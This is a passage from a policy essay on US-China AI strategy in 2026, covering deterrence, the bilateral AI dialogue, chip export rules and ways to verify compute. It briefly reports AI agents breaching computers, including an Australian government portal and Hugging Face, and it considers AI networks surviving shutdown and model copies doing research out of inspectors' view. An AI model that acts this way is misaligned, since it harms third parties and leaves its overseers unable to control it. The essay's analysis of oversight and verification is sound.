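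Delaney roughly estimates the odds of the prediction in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review from December 2025, using China as the state that might attack. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will act to stop it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down if China acts. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works, which he defines as slowing AI by at least six months. These are one person's judgements, and that threshold is modest compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

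Whether this outcome is desirable depends on how dangerous the alternatives are. Delaney argues that if alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing the United States to slow down could be worth some risk of war. But avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear war would be catastrophic enough and MAIM made one likely enough. A war fought to prevent an AI disaster could itself harm the whole world by causing a nuclear winter.

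### Deterrence with less need for attack

Several critics would keep part of MAIM but move its red line or change the threat. Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than a model's behaviour, and states would have more time to respond. But the world would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI, and governments would give up something valuable well before the danger was obvious.

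In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Assurances matter because, according to Schelling, a threat works only if the other side expects to escape harm by complying. China, for example, would have no reason to slow its AI development if it expected American sabotage anyway.

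In April 2026, another of those critics, Karl Mueller, co-authored a strategy that does not require anyone to slow down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, so that they could survive an attack and a rival would gain less from launching one. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want each side's projects to stay vulnerable.

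Resilience helps most if the main danger is a war between states that fear each other's progress. It helps much less against a loss of control. A network of AI systems that could survive a foreign attack might also survive its owner's attempt to shut it down, and an ally worried about an accident would gain nothing from knowing that American data centres were well protected.

Delaney recommends research on verification, whichever approach a government prefers. If inspectors could tell whether a data centre was running automated AI research, a rival would have a reason not to attack a harmless one, and an ally would have something practical to ask for.

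## What the United States and China have said and done

During 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but they also fought over the chips that AI runs on. They are still a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. Their conduct is some evidence of whether they think they share the danger, and it is stronger evidence when it involves a sacrifice. Helping a rival to test its models, or giving up a model of their own, would be stronger evidence than saying that people should control AI, because any leader can say that and fewer would do the other two.

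### From Lima to Washington

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and there was no sign that China wanted to leave the decision to a machine, so neither side gave up much by agreeing. Three days later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

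Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The centre, at Tsinghua University, had already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders signed nothing in May.

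The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* quotes a White House official as saying in September that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting" for the middle of the month. But the first round of the official dialogue did take place, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed it on 24 September, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Roytburg (2026) also confirmed it in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. These were the first such talks under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes. Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

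A White House fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington that week described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, but CBS News found no major breakthrough (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

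Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave the fullest American account of them on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the talks as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

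### What counts as an incident

The fact sheet did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each government would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

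Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in either country might meet it. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. July's attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The channel would have been little help at the time, because OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing.

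Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research institute in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries adopt common terms for AI risks. They need common terms because American officials now use "super intelligence" for any AI, including systems far below human ability, while Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence". In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an alert that uses it could be about a runaway agent or a hostile hacker, and the official who receives it needs to know which. Common terms would be fairly easy to agree on because neither side would have to give up any chips or models, but for the same reason an agreement would reveal little about whether either side was willing to hold back.

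### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The official Chinese account includes no reply from Trump on this point. It mentions an agreed action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

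BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails. Trump was vaguer that day. In iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he says that both men think it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails. When a reporter asked what those might be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The two leaders seem to have agreed that guardrails were a good idea, but not on any specific ones.

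The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would rule out a drone that chose its own targets, while the second might allow thousands of them if a person had ordered the operation. The difference matters to the Pentagon, which in September announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

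No American document shows which version is right. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* later reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

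Trump had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may therefore be willing to accept limited rules agreed with China, but not rules written jointly by many countries.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the United States and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date, and neither government appears to have published a result. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

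### A shared danger or a prize

The table compares how useful the main measures would be to a government that feared an accident anywhere and to one that mainly wanted to win.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | If the danger is shared | If AI is a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of AI incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public threshold | Useful, because other countries can protect themselves | Useful only to stop an accident from looking like an attack |
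| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Useful, because a rival has fewer accidents | Harmful, because a rival's AI becomes more reliable |
| Human involvement in major military action | Announced by Bessent, with no published text | Useful, because it makes an accidental war less likely | Cheap, while nobody defines "major" |
| Limits on a rival's access to chips | In force | Useful if the rival is the more careless builder | Useful, because the rival falls behind |

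If the United States and China exchanged testing methods, that would be the best evidence that both governments think they share the danger of losing control of AI. A government that thought only of winning would have little reason to offer such help. The exchange would also resemble the help with safety that Rendall and colleagues recommend. But Bessent has so far said only that he expects it to happen.

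Incident warnings are weaker evidence, because they show that both governments want to avoid a war over a misunderstanding, which they could want even if they thought AI would never escape anyone's control. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing for about another 15 years.

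The most detailed measure is meant to help the United States win the AI race. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips can still rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, and can cover chips that a data centre already owns.

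According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. Bessent's Treasury therefore helped write the rule while he was preparing to discuss shared risks with China.

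Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The United States had for months treated AI as a target for theft. In an April memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026).

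The official notice gives national security as the reason for the chip restrictions and does not mention loss of control. A government could also restrict chips because it feared a careless Chinese developer, and Amodei supports such controls partly for that reason. Domestic politics probably affected the timing, since Morrison Foerster reports that people expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of the diversion of chips to China.

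Each side also suspects the other of being careless. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. He thinks both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders. Both may therefore accept that an accident could harm them, while each thinks the other is more likely to cause it. This second belief increases Tan's saviour premium.

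### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for keeping chips from China is strongest if Chinese leaders would use them to race for superintelligence. Like Rendall and colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China is in such a race and warns that American talk of a race could start one (*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, 2025).

China's published plans support him. The "AI Plus" plan that its government issued in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but no date for building AGI. Chinese companies also give away the weights of some of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it believed those models were steps towards ruling the world. Even Bessent says, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that China has ordered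 few H200s, the most advanced American chips it can buy under licence. A country in a desperate race would probably buy the best chips it could get.

Another explanation, from Bessent, is that China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". Accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers could be part of a plan to win later. Some Chinese companies are also openly ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

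Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger case about what China's government has done so far. Its next steps are harder to predict, because a secret national project might leave few public traces, and a government can change its mind after watching a rival. Signs of such a project would include Chinese companies no longer releasing their best models, leading researchers no longer publishing, and the state gathering scattered chips into a few large sites.

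A state that misjudges how likely its rival is to hold back could start a race. In the earlier two-state example, when a catastrophe means a loss of 40 points, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 37 per cent likely to do the same. If China were 80 per cent likely to hold back but American leaders thought the figure was 20 per cent, the United States would race, and China would then have good reason to race too.

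### What inspectors would have to check

A promise to hold back would be more believable if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not check each other's compliance. An agreement on AI would have to cover the chips, the data centres that house them and the work the chips do.

Chips are a good place to start because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Manufacturers could register each chip, and inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message from a server in a known place can also help to show where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds to travel there and back, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai,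 about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Nvidia has built location software of this kind, which customers can choose to install.

Monitoring AI chips works only if both countries trust the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept American monitoring hardware in their data centres, and American officials would be just as wary of Chinese chips. A register would also miss chips that either country had secretly made or bought before the agreement.

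Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But 750 H100s, the number in the new American rule, draw only about half a megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary office building.

Whether inspectors could ignore such small sites depends on what the agreement limits. It might ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 100,000 of them would reach that limit in about a month, while 750 would need more than ten years, so the small sites would not matter much yet. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, after three years about 3,700 chips could do what takes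 100,000 today. The limit would have to fall, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give a log of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the log and inspectors repeated 50 parts, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified part.

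Researchers have worked out much of this in theory, but rival governments have never used it on each other's most advanced models. The approach also leaves a gap, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them. Thousands of copies of a finished model could be designing its successor without any large training run for inspectors to find. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know what the copies were working on, and a company would fear that the inspectors might steal its secrets.

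The checks might not have to be perfect, since in Gan's model even a modest chance of catching a cheat in time made cheating unattractive. Some of the record-keeping has already begun. Under the new American chip rule, exporters are expected to keep records of who owns the companies that rent computing power from foreign data centres. An inspector would also want this information, but for now only the United States can demand it, and it does so to keep China out of those data centres.

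### Countries outside the talks

An AI accident could easily harm a country outside the talks between Washington and Beijing, as an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal showed. Australia would not automatically receive a warning through the new channel, which connects only the United States and China. By contrast, a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify any other country the radiation might reach.

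Other countries have places to discuss AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), all 193 members of the United Nations could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in the summer of 2026. AI executives also met G7 leaders in France. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and a vote in Geneva cannot make an American or Chinese company stop a training run. Russia has a little more access to the American and Chinese leaders. After meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, President Vladimir Putin said that all three broadly agreed to watch for security threats from AI.

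The countries that supply or house the equipment have the most influence. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, depend on the United States for their security, so they would find it hard to use that influence against American wishes. Countries that host data centres have even less power. The new American rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

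Countries that host data centres can find out what is on their territory. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. If other host countries collected and published the same figures, those countries could help check an agreement between the United States and China without either government's permission.
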